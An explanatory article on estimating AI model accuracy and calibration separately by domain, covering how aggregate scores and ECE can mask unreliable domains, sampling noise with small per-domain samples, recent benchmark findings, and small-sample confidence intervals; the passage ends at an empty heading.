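# Estimating where an AI model is reliable: many domains, few test questions in each

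## How an overall score can hide unreliable domains

Developers and buyers judge AI models largely by benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with a way to grade each response. The result is usually one number, the share of questions the model answered correctly. A model might score 80% on a test that mixes law, medicine, chemistry and programming because it is about equally good at every subject, or because it is excellent at most and poor at a few. For someone who plans to use the model on tax questions, that difference matters more than the overall score.

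A domain is any category for which an evaluator reports reliability separately. It can be as broad as law or as narrow as tax law, and it need not be an academic subject. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) includes product lines and groups of users among the categories that evaluators report. Reporting results by domain is called disaggregated evaluation, and its main obstacle is cost. Each extra result requires running the model, grading its response, or both, and some responses need an expert grader. Kawano and colleagues cite usage fees of $9,337 for running one model through HELM, a large benchmark suite. A budget that is ample for one overall score leaves little for each domain when it is divided among dozens.

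### Accuracy, confidence and calibration

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Confidence is the probability a model assigns to its own answer. Evaluators can ask the model to state its confidence ("80% sure") or compute it from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies often do not expose those probabilities, so stated confidence is the only measure that works for every model.

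Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct, about 60% of those it gives at 60%, and so on.

The standard summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, an evaluator sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, drops the sign, and averages the gaps, giving each bin weight in proportion to its number of answers:

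ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

The evaluator chooses the bins. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) used ten bins of equal width plus an eleventh for answers given with complete certainty. Because ECE doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low, the paper also reported overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy. Its 11 models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, so overconfidence was 9 points.

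### How errors cancel

Suppose a model gives every answer at 80% confidence. Half of its questions come from domain A, where it is right 95% of the time, and half from domain B, where it is right 65% of the time.

| | Questions | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain A | 500 | 475 | 95% | 80% | −15 points |
| Domain B | 500 | 325 | 65% | 80% | +15 points |
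| Both together | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 80% | 0 |

All 1,000 answers fall into the same bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 80%. The overall ECE is therefore zero, which indicates perfect calibration, even though each domain on its own has an ECE of 15 points. The two errors cancel because the formula averages within the bin before taking the absolute value of the gap. A user who asks only about domain B sees "80%" on every answer, but 35% of those answers are wrong.

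The overall accuracy also changes with the mix of questions. If nine-tenths of a customer's questions are in domain B, the same model will be right 68% of the time.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, trace the problem to the usual check's assumption that answers with the same confidence are interchangeable, whatever their subject. In their artificial data, which had one overconfident cluster, one underconfident and one calibrated, the overall plot of accuracy against confidence looked nearly perfect. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) reported the same effect in a system that forecasts whether AI agents will complete their tasks. The overall gaps on the system's two outputs were 1.7 and 4.2 points, but three individual categories had gaps of 10 to 14 points.

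One partial remedy is to compute the error within each domain and then average across domains. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) uses this as its main reporting rule because easy, high-accuracy domains would otherwise dominate the figure and hide poor calibration in the hard ones. For the table above, this method would give an error of 15 points instead of zero. However, the average doesn't show which domain is poorly calibrated, and it only works if each domain has enough questions.

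### What twenty questions can reveal

Evaluators often have too few questions in each domain to estimate its accuracy precisely. If an evaluator has 1,000 graded questions, 20 in each of 50 domains, and a model gets 800 right, the overall accuracy of 80% is quite precise, but the accuracy for each domain is not. The standard error measures how imprecise each estimate is.

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured average and the true value when the only source of error is the luck of the sample. An answer scores 1 if correct and 0 if not, so if the true accuracy is p, the variance of one score is p(1 − p). Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends that evaluators print this figure beside every score. For one domain in the example it is

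√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.089, or about 9 percentage points.

The standard error for each domain is a little under two questions out of 20. The conventional 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so a domain with 16 correct answers has an interval from roughly 62% to 98%. For all 1,000 questions together, the standard error is 1.3 points. Reducing each domain's standard error to 3 points would take about 180 questions per domain, or 9,000 in total.

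Noise this large can cause errors in both directions. If true accuracy were 80% in all 50 domains, about four would score 65% or lower. A domain with a true accuracy of 65% has a 12% chance of scoring 80% or higher.

These figures assume the 20 questions are independent. If several of them concern the same passage or the same legal case, the model will tend to get them right or wrong together, and the real uncertainty is larger. Miller found that on one reading-comprehension benchmark, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence.

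Small samples distort ECE more than accuracy. Suppose a model answers 20 questions in a domain, each with 80% confidence, and its true accuracy there is 80%, so it is perfectly calibrated. All the answers fall in one bin, so the measured ECE is the distance between observed accuracy and 80%. It is zero only if exactly 16 answers are correct, which happens about 22% of the time. The standard error of the observed accuracy is about 9 points, and the average size of a normally distributed error is about 0.8 standard errors, so the expected ECE is about 7 points from noise alone. Spreading the answers over more bins makes this worse. With five answers at each of 65%, 75%, 85% and 95% confidence, a perfectly calibrated domain has an expected ECE of nearly 14 points.

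The noise in ECE also doesn't average out across domains. Errors in measured accuracy can be positive or negative, so they tend to cancel, but ECE can never fall below zero. An evaluator who averaged the ECEs of 50 perfectly calibrated domains would still report about 7 points, a systematic error that statisticians call bias. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this bias in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* by simulating a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times with 200 examples and 15 bins. The measured calibration errors were consistently large, and the bias was most severe when the model was well calibrated.

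Results from language models fit that pattern. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) measured ECE on repeated random subsets of one dataset and found an average of 26.3 points with 50 examples and 24.0 with 500. The upward bias is modest here, as expected for a badly calibrated model, but the spread between subsets was five times as large with 50 examples as with 500. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), a practical guide to adjusting confidence scores, estimates that chance produces an expected ECE of 20 points for a group of 25 items.

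Roelofs and colleagues identify estimators with less bias, but there seems to be a limit to how much a better formula can help. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) derives a floor on the error of any ECE estimate. This floor shrinks with the cube root of the number of questions, while the error in accuracy shrinks with the square root, so halving the error takes eight times as many questions for calibration and four times as many for accuracy. The calibration estimate improves more slowly because wide bins average together answers with different gaps, while narrow bins hold too few answers to measure the gap well. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, Wang puts the floor at about 2.8 points for calibration and 0.6 for accuracy. With 20 questions and a 20% error rate, the same formula gives a calibration floor above 20 points. This figure is only an order of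 magnitude, since the theory determines the rate of improvement more precisely than the constant in front. Wang also shows that an evaluator who can choose which confidence levels to test does better than this.

### Three things an evaluator might want to know

"How good is the model at tax law?" can mean several things. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two of them. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those.

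Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need different error bars. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. An evaluator who asks the model the 20 tax questions a hundred times each will know its benchmark accuracy almost exactly. Its generalized accuracy will remain uncertain however often the questions are repeated, because those 20 may be easier or harder than tax questions in general. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from randomness in the answers. In a worked example where difficulty varies evenly from impossible to trivial, even unlimited repetition removes only two-thirds of the variance.

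The 9-point standard error above is for generalized accuracy. The standard error for benchmark accuracy is smaller, and is zero if the model gives the same answer every time. Which accuracy is used can change a conclusion. According to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the publication, some pairs of models tested on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

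Someone deploying a model usually cares about generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on questions that nobody has asked yet. In some cases, though, the target is a fixed set. Kawano and colleagues, for example, measure a full set of cases, such as every customer conversation in a given period, by grading a random sample of it.

Calibration has to be estimated separately from accuracy, because a model can be accurate in a domain and still be poorly calibrated there. Suppose a model is right 55% of the time on organic chemistry, with 55% confidence, and 90% of the time on contract law, with 99% confidence. It is less accurate in chemistry, but its confidence there matches its accuracy, so a user can act on it. In contract law, a user who trusts the 99% expects one error in a hundred answers and gets ten.

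Michael and colleagues found that confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does, which gives some reason to expect mismatches like this. The result is overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones. A domain can therefore have high accuracy and still be miscalibrated because confidence is too low.

A model can also be well calibrated without its confidence helping to tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that gives 80% confidence to every answer in a domain where it is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the errors. How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones does not necessarily track accuracy. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), which covers 33 models on MMLU, the group of subjects with the lowest average accuracy was not the group where confidence separated them worst.

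### Decisions that need domain estimates

The simplest decision is whether to deploy a model at all for a given kind of work. If a firm requires 75% accuracy on tax questions, a score of 16 out of 20 is not enough to show that the model meets that requirement, because the interval around that score extends well below 75%.

Choosing between models is harder because both scores are noisy. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) tested models on 6,000 questions in six broad fields and found that the leading model came from one of three companies, depending on the field. They conclude that buyers should choose a model for their own use case rather than by general performance. But with 20 questions per domain, the difference between two models that each score about 80% has a standard error of nearly 13 percentage points if their results are independent. Comparing the models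 question by question usually reduces this error. Rankings based on a whole benchmark can also be uncertain. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such comparisons, re-analyzed a public leaderboard and found that a third of the gaps between neighboring models were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

Routing automates that choice by sending each query to the model most likely to handle it well. In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that no model led in every domain. The best routing methods performed about as well as a simple rule that assigns each dataset to the model most accurate on it, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from knowing accuracy by domain. Errors in those accuracy estimates can therefore send queries to the wrong model.

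Finally, a model can abstain when its confidence is below some threshold. This depends on a given confidence level corresponding to the same accuracy in every domain. In the two-domain example, no single threshold helps, because a threshold of 75% lets through every answer, including all the errors in domain B, and a threshold of 85% blocks every answer, including the reliable ones in domain A.

Researchers have proposed several ways to make such decisions with little data. The simplest is a direct estimate, which uses only a domain's own graded answers and so has a wide interval. Pooling narrows the interval by also using results from other domains. Statistical tests identify domains whose failures are too large to attribute to chance, with a correction because some of 50 domains will look bad by chance alone. Recalibration adjusts the model's confidence within each domain so that answers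 given with 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time in that domain. In selective prediction, the model abstains often enough to keep its error rate under a set limit in each domain.

The sharpest disagreement is over pooling, because it makes noisy estimates more stable but can also make a failing domain look closer to average. Another disagreement is over how to define the domains, since a model's failures may not follow the subject labels an evaluator chose.

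## Differences between domains measured in recent models

The value of domain estimates to an evaluator depends on how much a model's true reliability varies between domains. Researchers have looked for this variation both in models' knowledge and in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. A measured gap between two domains can come from the subject matter, but also from a small sample or from differences in question format or difficulty.

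### Factual recall in 42 topics

The broadest comparison is AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall. Jackson and colleagues ran 36 models on 6,000 short-answer questions in 42 topics, grouped into six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. They gave the models no search tools and told them in the prompt that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. Another model graded each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

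The main score is the Omniscience Index, which runs from −100 to 100:

Omniscience Index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

A wrong answer cancels a right one, and an abstention costs nothing. The benchmark also has a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right:

Hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)

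These measures distinguish models that have the same accuracy. xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 each answered 39% of the questions correctly, but Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%. Grok 4 therefore answered about 39% of all questions incorrectly and GPT-5 about 49%, so their indexes were near 0 and −10. Only three models scored above zero, the score a model would get by abstaining on every question.

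Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest overall index, 4.8, and also led in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Weaker models were also uneven across domains. Grok 4 Fast ranked 16th overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

Sampling noise is large for single topics. The average topic has 143 questions, so for a model with 36% accuracy, like Claude 4.1 Opus, the standard error is

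√(0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 143) ≈ 0.04, or 4 percentage points,

and the 95% interval extends about 8 points either way. The index is noisier than accuracy because a question can add a point or subtract one. For the same model, its interval extends about 13 points either way. These errors matter most when someone picks out the extremes. If a model were equally accurate in all 42 topics, its best and worst measured topics would still typically differ by about 17 points.

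If the six domains are equal in size, each has about 1,000 questions, which is enough to detect large gaps. But the leading models were close, with Grok 4 about 5 points behind Claude 4.1 Opus overall. On 1,000 questions, the difference between their indexes has a standard error of nearly 4 points if their results are independent. Even if Claude's true lead were 5 points in every domain, Grok 4 would score higher in two or more of the six about one time in ten. Comparing the models question by question would probably reduce the error, but Jackson and colleagues show the domain results as a color-coded chart without intervals. The change of leader from domain to domain is therefore suggestive but not conclusive.

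The researchers checked how much scores changed between runs. Ten repetitions for a sample of models gave almost identical indexes, so they ran the full test once per model. This check measures variation from randomness in the answers, but not from the choice of questions.

Differences in average score between domains are harder to interpret than rankings of models within a domain. An AI agent wrote the questions from published sources, and the developers tested them on models from many companies to make sure they were hard enough. Models may score lower in law than in health only because the agent wrote harder law questions. Rankings within law avoid this problem because every model answers the same questions.

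Jackson and colleagues have publicly released a tenth of the questions, but warn that this set is too small for results by domain or topic. It has about 14 questions per topic, fewer than the 20 per domain in the example above, so each topic's score has a standard error of about 13 points.

The best scores have risen a great deal since the original paper came out in 2025. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the benchmark, removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On its leaderboard for *AA-Omniscience v1.1* at the start of November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with an index of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but was not among the top three on the index, so it must have answered fewer than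 half the questions correctly and abstained on most of the rest.

Artificial Analysis still presents domain results as a chart that colors each domain separately, from its lowest-scoring model to its highest. A reader can see which models do relatively well in law, but the colors would be the same whether first and last place were 2 points apart or 20.

### How informative confidence is in each subject

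Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, measured by subject whether a user can tell a model's good answers from its bad ones, which recall scores do not show. Four small open models (two versions of Meta's Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Google's Gemma 2) each answered 5,000 questions. All the questions came from one trivia benchmark, TriviaQA, so that the format stayed the same. Cacioli measured confidence as the average log-probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer.

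The study borrows from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that separates how well an observer can distinguish two states from how readily the observer reports one of them. Here the two states are a correct answer and an incorrect one. The main metric is the amount of information that confidence carries about correctness, as a share of the total uncertainty about correctness:

I(correct; confidence) ÷ H(correct)

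The numerator is the mutual information between confidence and correctness, and the denominator is the entropy of correctness. If a model is right half the time, the entropy is one bit, and a value of 0.3 means that knowing the model's confidence removes 0.3 bits of that uncertainty. A value of 0 means that confidence doesn't help predict whether an answer is correct, as with the perfectly calibrated model above that gives 80% confidence to every answer.

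| Domain | Llama 3 Instruct | Mistral | Llama 3 Base | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.256 | 0.079 |
| Geography | 0.241 | 0.184 | 0.284 | 0.084 |
| History and politics | 0.244 | 0.192 | 0.297 | 0.143 |
| Arts and literature | 0.314 | 0.213 | 0.324 | 0.191 |
| Sports | 0.350 | 0.213 | 0.269 | 0.127 |
| Pop culture and entertainment | 0.345 | 0.303 | 0.331 | 0.275 |

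Confidence was least informative on science and technology for all four models. Cacioli's intervals for each model's overall value extend about 0.02 either way on 5,000 questions. Science and technology had 634 questions, so its intervals should be nearly three times as wide, about 0.05 either way. By that rough standard, the gap between science and arts is well above the noise for Llama 3 Instruct and Gemma 2, and borderline for the other two. Gemma 2's gap between science and geography, 0.005, is negligible.

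The agreement among the four models is stronger evidence than any single gap, but they all answered the same 634 questions. If confidence happens to be misleading on many of those questions, all four models will look weak. The result is therefore more certain for this set of questions than for science and technology in general.

Difficulty is a less likely explanation here than in most such studies, though the evidence is indirect. Cacioli also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Higher temperatures made all four models less accurate, but in three of them confidence stayed about as informative. So being wrong more often does not by itself make confidence less informative. However, random word choice may not affect confidence the way a harder question does.

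The top-ranked domain can depend on which domains are listed. An earlier version of the paper listed only four and ranked arts and literature first for every model. The July 2026 revision puts pop culture first for three models and sports first for Llama 3 Instruct, but arts and literature is still the strongest of the original four.

The weakest domain changed because the grading program was corrected. The original program compared each answer with a list of accepted answers and often rejected a correct answer inside a longer sentence. Human reviewers found that it had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. After the correction, Mistral's accuracy rose from 43% to 56%, and Gemma 2's weakest domain changed from geography to science and technology. The correction also removed the earlier version's main finding about models, that the less accurate ones had more informative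 confidence. Reviewers judged that 18% of the answers the new program rejected were still correct. Adding more questions does not reduce this kind of error, and standard errors don't include it.

All four models are small and at least two years old. It is not known whether science and technology is also the weak subject for the largest current models.

### Trivia, mathematics and logic

Newer models show much larger differences, but the question sets compared differ in more than subject. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 750 TriviaQA questions, 500 mathematical problems from an online forum and 400 logic puzzles. Each model stated its confidence before attempting each problem and again after seeing its own answer. The table gives the AUROC for the second confidence rating, with 95% intervals. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer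 has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| | GPT-5.4: ECE, points | GPT-5.4: AUROC | Sonnet 4.6: ECE, points | Sonnet 4.6: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 19.4 ± 2.1 | 0.61 ± 0.05 | 7.7 ± 2.4 | 0.70 ± 0.05 |
| Mathematics | 31.5 ± 4.5 | 0.75 ± 0.05 | 10.8 ± 6.4 | 0.79 ± 0.09 |
| Logic | 28.6 ± 4.1 | 0.69 ± 0.05 | 47.2 ± 5.3 | 0.70 ± 0.05 |

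Sonnet 4.6's scores on logic and trivia differ by nearly 40 points, far more than sampling noise would explain. GPT-5.4's differ by 9 points, which is also clearly more than noise. The gap between mathematics and trivia exceeds the noise for GPT-5.4, but Sonnet 4.6's 3-point gap does not.

The two metrics rank the domains differently. GPT-5.4 had its lowest calibration error on trivia, but its confidence was also worst there at separating right answers from wrong ones. An evaluator who plans to adjust the model's confidence later might prefer the mathematics result, because lowering confidence that is consistently too high is much easier than adding information it never contained.

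Measured calibration also depends on whether the evaluator asks for a model's confidence before or after it answers. On logic puzzles, GPT-5.4's calibration error fell from 48 points before it answered to 29 afterward, while Sonnet 4.6's rose from 34 to 47. GPT-5.4 was therefore better calibrated than Sonnet 4.6 on logic only when asked afterward. A claim that a model is overconfident in some domain needs to include how the evaluator asked for its confidence.

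These gaps do not show that logic as a subject is the problem. Each domain comes from a different benchmark with its own format and grading rules. Kale also limited responses to 450 tokens, or a few hundred words, which could have cut off some long solutions before they reached an answer. And the puzzles appear to have been much harder than the trivia. The study's Brier scores give a rough idea of how much. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model gave the same confidence p to every answer and had accuracy a, its score would be

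(p − a)² + a(1 − a).

Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.114 on trivia and 0.456 on logic. If we substitute the calibration errors above for the gap between p and a, the formula gives an accuracy of about 88% on trivia and 37% on logic. These figures are approximate because the model's confidence varied between answers, but such a large difference in accuracy could explain much of the difference in calibration.

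Another part of the study comes closer to isolating a single cause. Kale translated all three question sets into Marathi, a language of western India, keeping the required knowledge the same. Calibration errors changed by 5 points or less. Native speakers then wrote 201 new questions in Marathi about local events. Sonnet 4.6's calibration error after answering was 25.5 points on these questions, compared with 7.7 on English trivia. For GPT-5.4, the errors were 28.7 and 19.4 points.

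Both increases are probably larger than sampling noise, although the margin for GPT-5.4 is small. They suggest that missing knowledge hurts calibration more than an unfamiliar language does. But the local questions were also written and scored differently from the trivia, with partial credit for incomplete answers. Kale therefore does not attribute the whole gap to local knowledge.

### Difficulty as an alternative explanation

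The clearest evidence that difficulty alone can produce such gaps comes from LifeEval, a test by Michael and colleagues in which the subject and format stay the same. Each prompt gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model estimates the person's age at death, then gives the probability that this estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables provide the true probability, so the comparison has none of the noise of a small graded sample.

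When the guess had to be within one year, the models averaged 34% confidence and the true probability was 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, they averaged 81% confidence and the true probability was 92%. The models were therefore overconfident on the first version and underconfident on the second, although both used the same kind of question. An evaluator who labeled the two versions as separate domains would report a large difference between them.

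Difficulty affected overconfidence much less in models that reason at length before they answer. For every 10-point rise in difficulty, overconfidence rose by about 7 points in ordinary chat models and by less than 2 in reasoning models. Since the strongest current models all reason this way, difficulty may explain less of their variation on questions like these.

Results in mathematics suggest that question difficulty still explains a good deal of the variation in calibration. The easiest mathematics questions are in ConfidenceBench, where ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, 50 of each of four types. The mathematics questions are multi-step calculations with square roots and rounding, and nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on them. On the forum problems in Kale's study, calibration errors were 11 and 32 points.

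The hardest questions are open research problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis and estimate its chance of settling each one, which had to be at least 50%. The model then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers removed 13 problems, mostly because someone had already solved them or the statement was defective. On the remaining 87, the average forecast was 62%, which implies about 54 solutions. The model solved nine, or 10% (95% interval 5.5% to 18.5%). The calibration error was 51 percentage points.

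That gap is too large to be sampling noise, but the way the model chose the problems could explain part of it, because a model is more likely to list a conjecture when it overestimates its chance of finding a proof. The model was also predicting whether it would find a proof, which is a different task from judging an answer it has already given.

The forecasts were somewhat better at ranking the problems. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures it had given at least a 75% chance, and five of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.71, but with only nine successes its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.9. Five of the nine solutions came from two groups of related problems, so the real uncertainty is larger.

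The three mathematics results come from different models and different ways of asking for confidence, so they are not a controlled comparison. They still show that "mathematics" is too broad a label to predict calibration. A model reported to be well calibrated in mathematics could be well calibrated on arithmetic but off by 50 points on research problems.

Other question types in ConfidenceBench show how the format can matter. For one type, the answers are unknowable by design, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Models tended to give their answers 25% confidence, which is right for a blind guess among four options, but ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that high-performing models were correct far more often than that. One possible reason is that question writers leave hints in the options. The same models might do no better than chance if they had to name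 the color themselves.

Chance could also account for some of the excess. A model with a true success rate of 25% would score between 13% and 37% on most sets of 50 such questions. The study's error bars don't reflect this variation, because they measure the spread between three runs on the same questions. With 50 questions per type, ConfidenceBench can detect severe failures, such as the strong overconfidence of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on spatial reasoning and on recalling words from books, but it can't reliably rank the stronger models within a type.

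### Professional work

Results on tests that imitate professional work also depend on difficulty within a single field. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave models from six leading companies 41 questions about a synthetic set of finance and insurance documents. Each model tried each question three times with only the relevant documents and three times with the full set.

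When only the relevant documents were present, GPT-5.6 Sol gave at least 90% confidence to all 123 of its answers. Its average confidence was 98.5%, and its accuracy was 83%. Claude Fable 5 gave at least 90% confidence to 97 answers. Its average confidence in those answers was 94.5%, and 95% of them were correct. Each question was attempted three times and those attempts are not independent, so the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy could extend as far as 12 points either way, which is still less than its overconfidence of nearly 16 points. The two models differ in calibration on the same finance questions, so finance is not a domain where models in general are overconfident.

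Accuracy depended heavily on how many documents a model had to combine. With only the relevant documents present, all six models correctly answered every question that required two linked look-ups. On questions that required five, their accuracy ranged from 55% to 86%. Adding the irrelevant documents lowered overall accuracy on the same questions by 4 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model. A model's accuracy on a firm's own financial questions could therefore be well above or below a benchmark's figure for finance, depending on how many steps the questions take and how well the firm organizes its files.

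Grading again introduced errors, because the program that scored the answers sometimes rejected correct ones for their wording, such as a date in a different format. Under the original scoring, models had given at least 80% confidence to 72% of their wrong answers in the full collection. After a provisional review of the grading, that share fell to about 50%. Sánchez concludes that confident errors are common under either scoring but that neither percentage is reliable.

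All of these studies use benchmarks or constructed tests. None compares a deployed model's confidence with what later happened to patients, legal clients or customers, so they do not estimate miscalibration by domain in real use. Sánchez describes one incident from actual work, in which Fable 5 combined accurate tables with three false statements about a study's design. This shows that such errors occur, but not how often or whether they are more common in some fields than others.

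Models may be better or worse calibrated in real use than on benchmarks. Benchmark authors often select questions that models get wrong, which tends to exaggerate overconfidence. But users also ask about local or private matters that few benchmarks include, and the Marathi results suggest that calibration is worse on those questions. A firm that wants to know how reliable a model is on its customers' tax questions will have to grade the model's answers to a sample of them.

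## Measuring each domain from its own sample

Direct estimates, which use only a domain's own graded answers, are appealing because they need few assumptions. If the questions are a random sample from the domain, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all the samples an evaluator could have drawn equals the true accuracy. This holds even if the domain is unlike every other. Suppose a model's true accuracy is about 80% in most domains but 40% in one. Direct estimates for that domain will average 40%, however well the model does elsewhere. A reader can also check an estimate by going through 20 answers.

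A direct estimate is noisy, so it is only as useful as the interval around it. The usual way of computing that interval doesn't work well with 20 questions.

### Intervals for small samples

If p̂ is the observed accuracy, the usual 95% interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) ÷ n)

This interval relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed. Twenty scores are few for this approximation, and the formula also uses the observed accuracy in place of the unknown true one. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, showing no uncertainty about the model's true accuracy. With 17, 18 or 19 correct, the interval extends above 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows both problems in real results from a 20-question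 test of tool use.

Three other intervals avoid these problems.

The Wilson interval computes the standard error from each candidate value of the true accuracy. It contains every p for which the observed accuracy lies within 1.96 standard errors of p:

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, whose two solutions are the ends of the interval. For 16 correct out of 20, they are 58.4% and 91.9%. The interval is centered on 75%, below the observed 80%, because lower accuracies produce more variable scores and so are harder to rule out.

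The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower end is the accuracy at which a model would have a 2.5% chance of getting 16 or more right, and its upper end is the accuracy at which it would have a 2.5% chance of getting 16 or fewer right.

The Beta posterior comes from Bayesian statistics. The evaluator starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. After 16 correct answers and 4 wrong ones, the updated distribution is Beta(17, 5), with one added to each count. The interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

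The table compares the four methods on a domain with 20 questions. The last two columns give the interval coverage, calculated from the binomial distribution. Coverage is how often the interval contains the true accuracy, and it should be 95%.

| | 16 of 20 correct | 20 of 20 correct | Interval coverage if true accuracy is 80% | Interval coverage if true accuracy is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 62.5% to 97.5% | 100% to 100% | 92% | 64% |
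| Wilson | 58.4% to 91.9% | 83.9% to 100% | 96% | 92% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 56.3% to 94.3% | 83.2% to 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Beta posterior | 58.1% to 91.8% | 83.9% to 99.9% | 96% | 92% |

Confidence intervals based on the normal approximation are least reliable in the domains where a model is most accurate. When true accuracy is 95%, a sample of 20 questions has a 36% chance of containing no errors, which produces a zero-width interval at 100% that excludes the true value.

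The choice of interval can change a decision. Suppose the firm that requires 75% accuracy on tax questions deploys a model only if the whole interval lies above that mark. Under the normal approximation, 18 correct answers out of 20 are enough, while the other three methods require 19. A model whose true accuracy is exactly 75% has a 9% chance of getting at least 18 right and a 2% chance of getting at least 19. The second figure is close to the 2.5% that a 95% interval should allow. The Beta posterior also directly gives the probability that true accuracy exceeds 75%, which is 63% after 16 correct answers out of 20.

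These intervals can also reveal some calibration failures. Measuring a domain's ECE takes many questions, but checking a single confidence level only requires estimating one proportion. If a model gives 20 contract-law answers at 99% confidence and 18 are correct, the Wilson interval for its accuracy on them runs from 70% to 97%. The interval excludes 99%, so even this small sample is evidence of overconfidence.

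Bowyer and colleagues compared the methods by simulation. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%, then generated 200 sets of results for each accuracy at each test size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Even with 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Beta intervals contained it at close to the stated rate at every size, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

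The simulation somewhat favors the Beta posterior because the researchers drew accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. When they drew accuracies from narrower ranges, the Beta intervals became too wide in small samples, which is a safer error than being too narrow.

The bootstrap, a popular alternative, did as badly as the normal approximation. It resamples the graded answers many times with replacement and measures how much the average varies. If all 20 answers are correct, every resample is all correct too, so the interval again has zero width. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) ran separate simulations for samples of 15 to 100 questions and reached the same conclusions. Arawjo recommends Wilson intervals for accuracy and strongly advises against the bootstrap below 100 questions. Arawjo's software reports no statistics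 for fewer than 15.

There is less agreement on which of the better intervals to use. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that the Wilson interval's coverage fell as low as 89%, with 11 questions and 95% true accuracy, and considers Clopper-Pearson's extra width a modest drawback. An evaluator who would rather delay a good model than approve a bad one has reason to choose Clopper-Pearson. The difference between the two intervals is small compared with the width of either.

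### How many questions a domain needs

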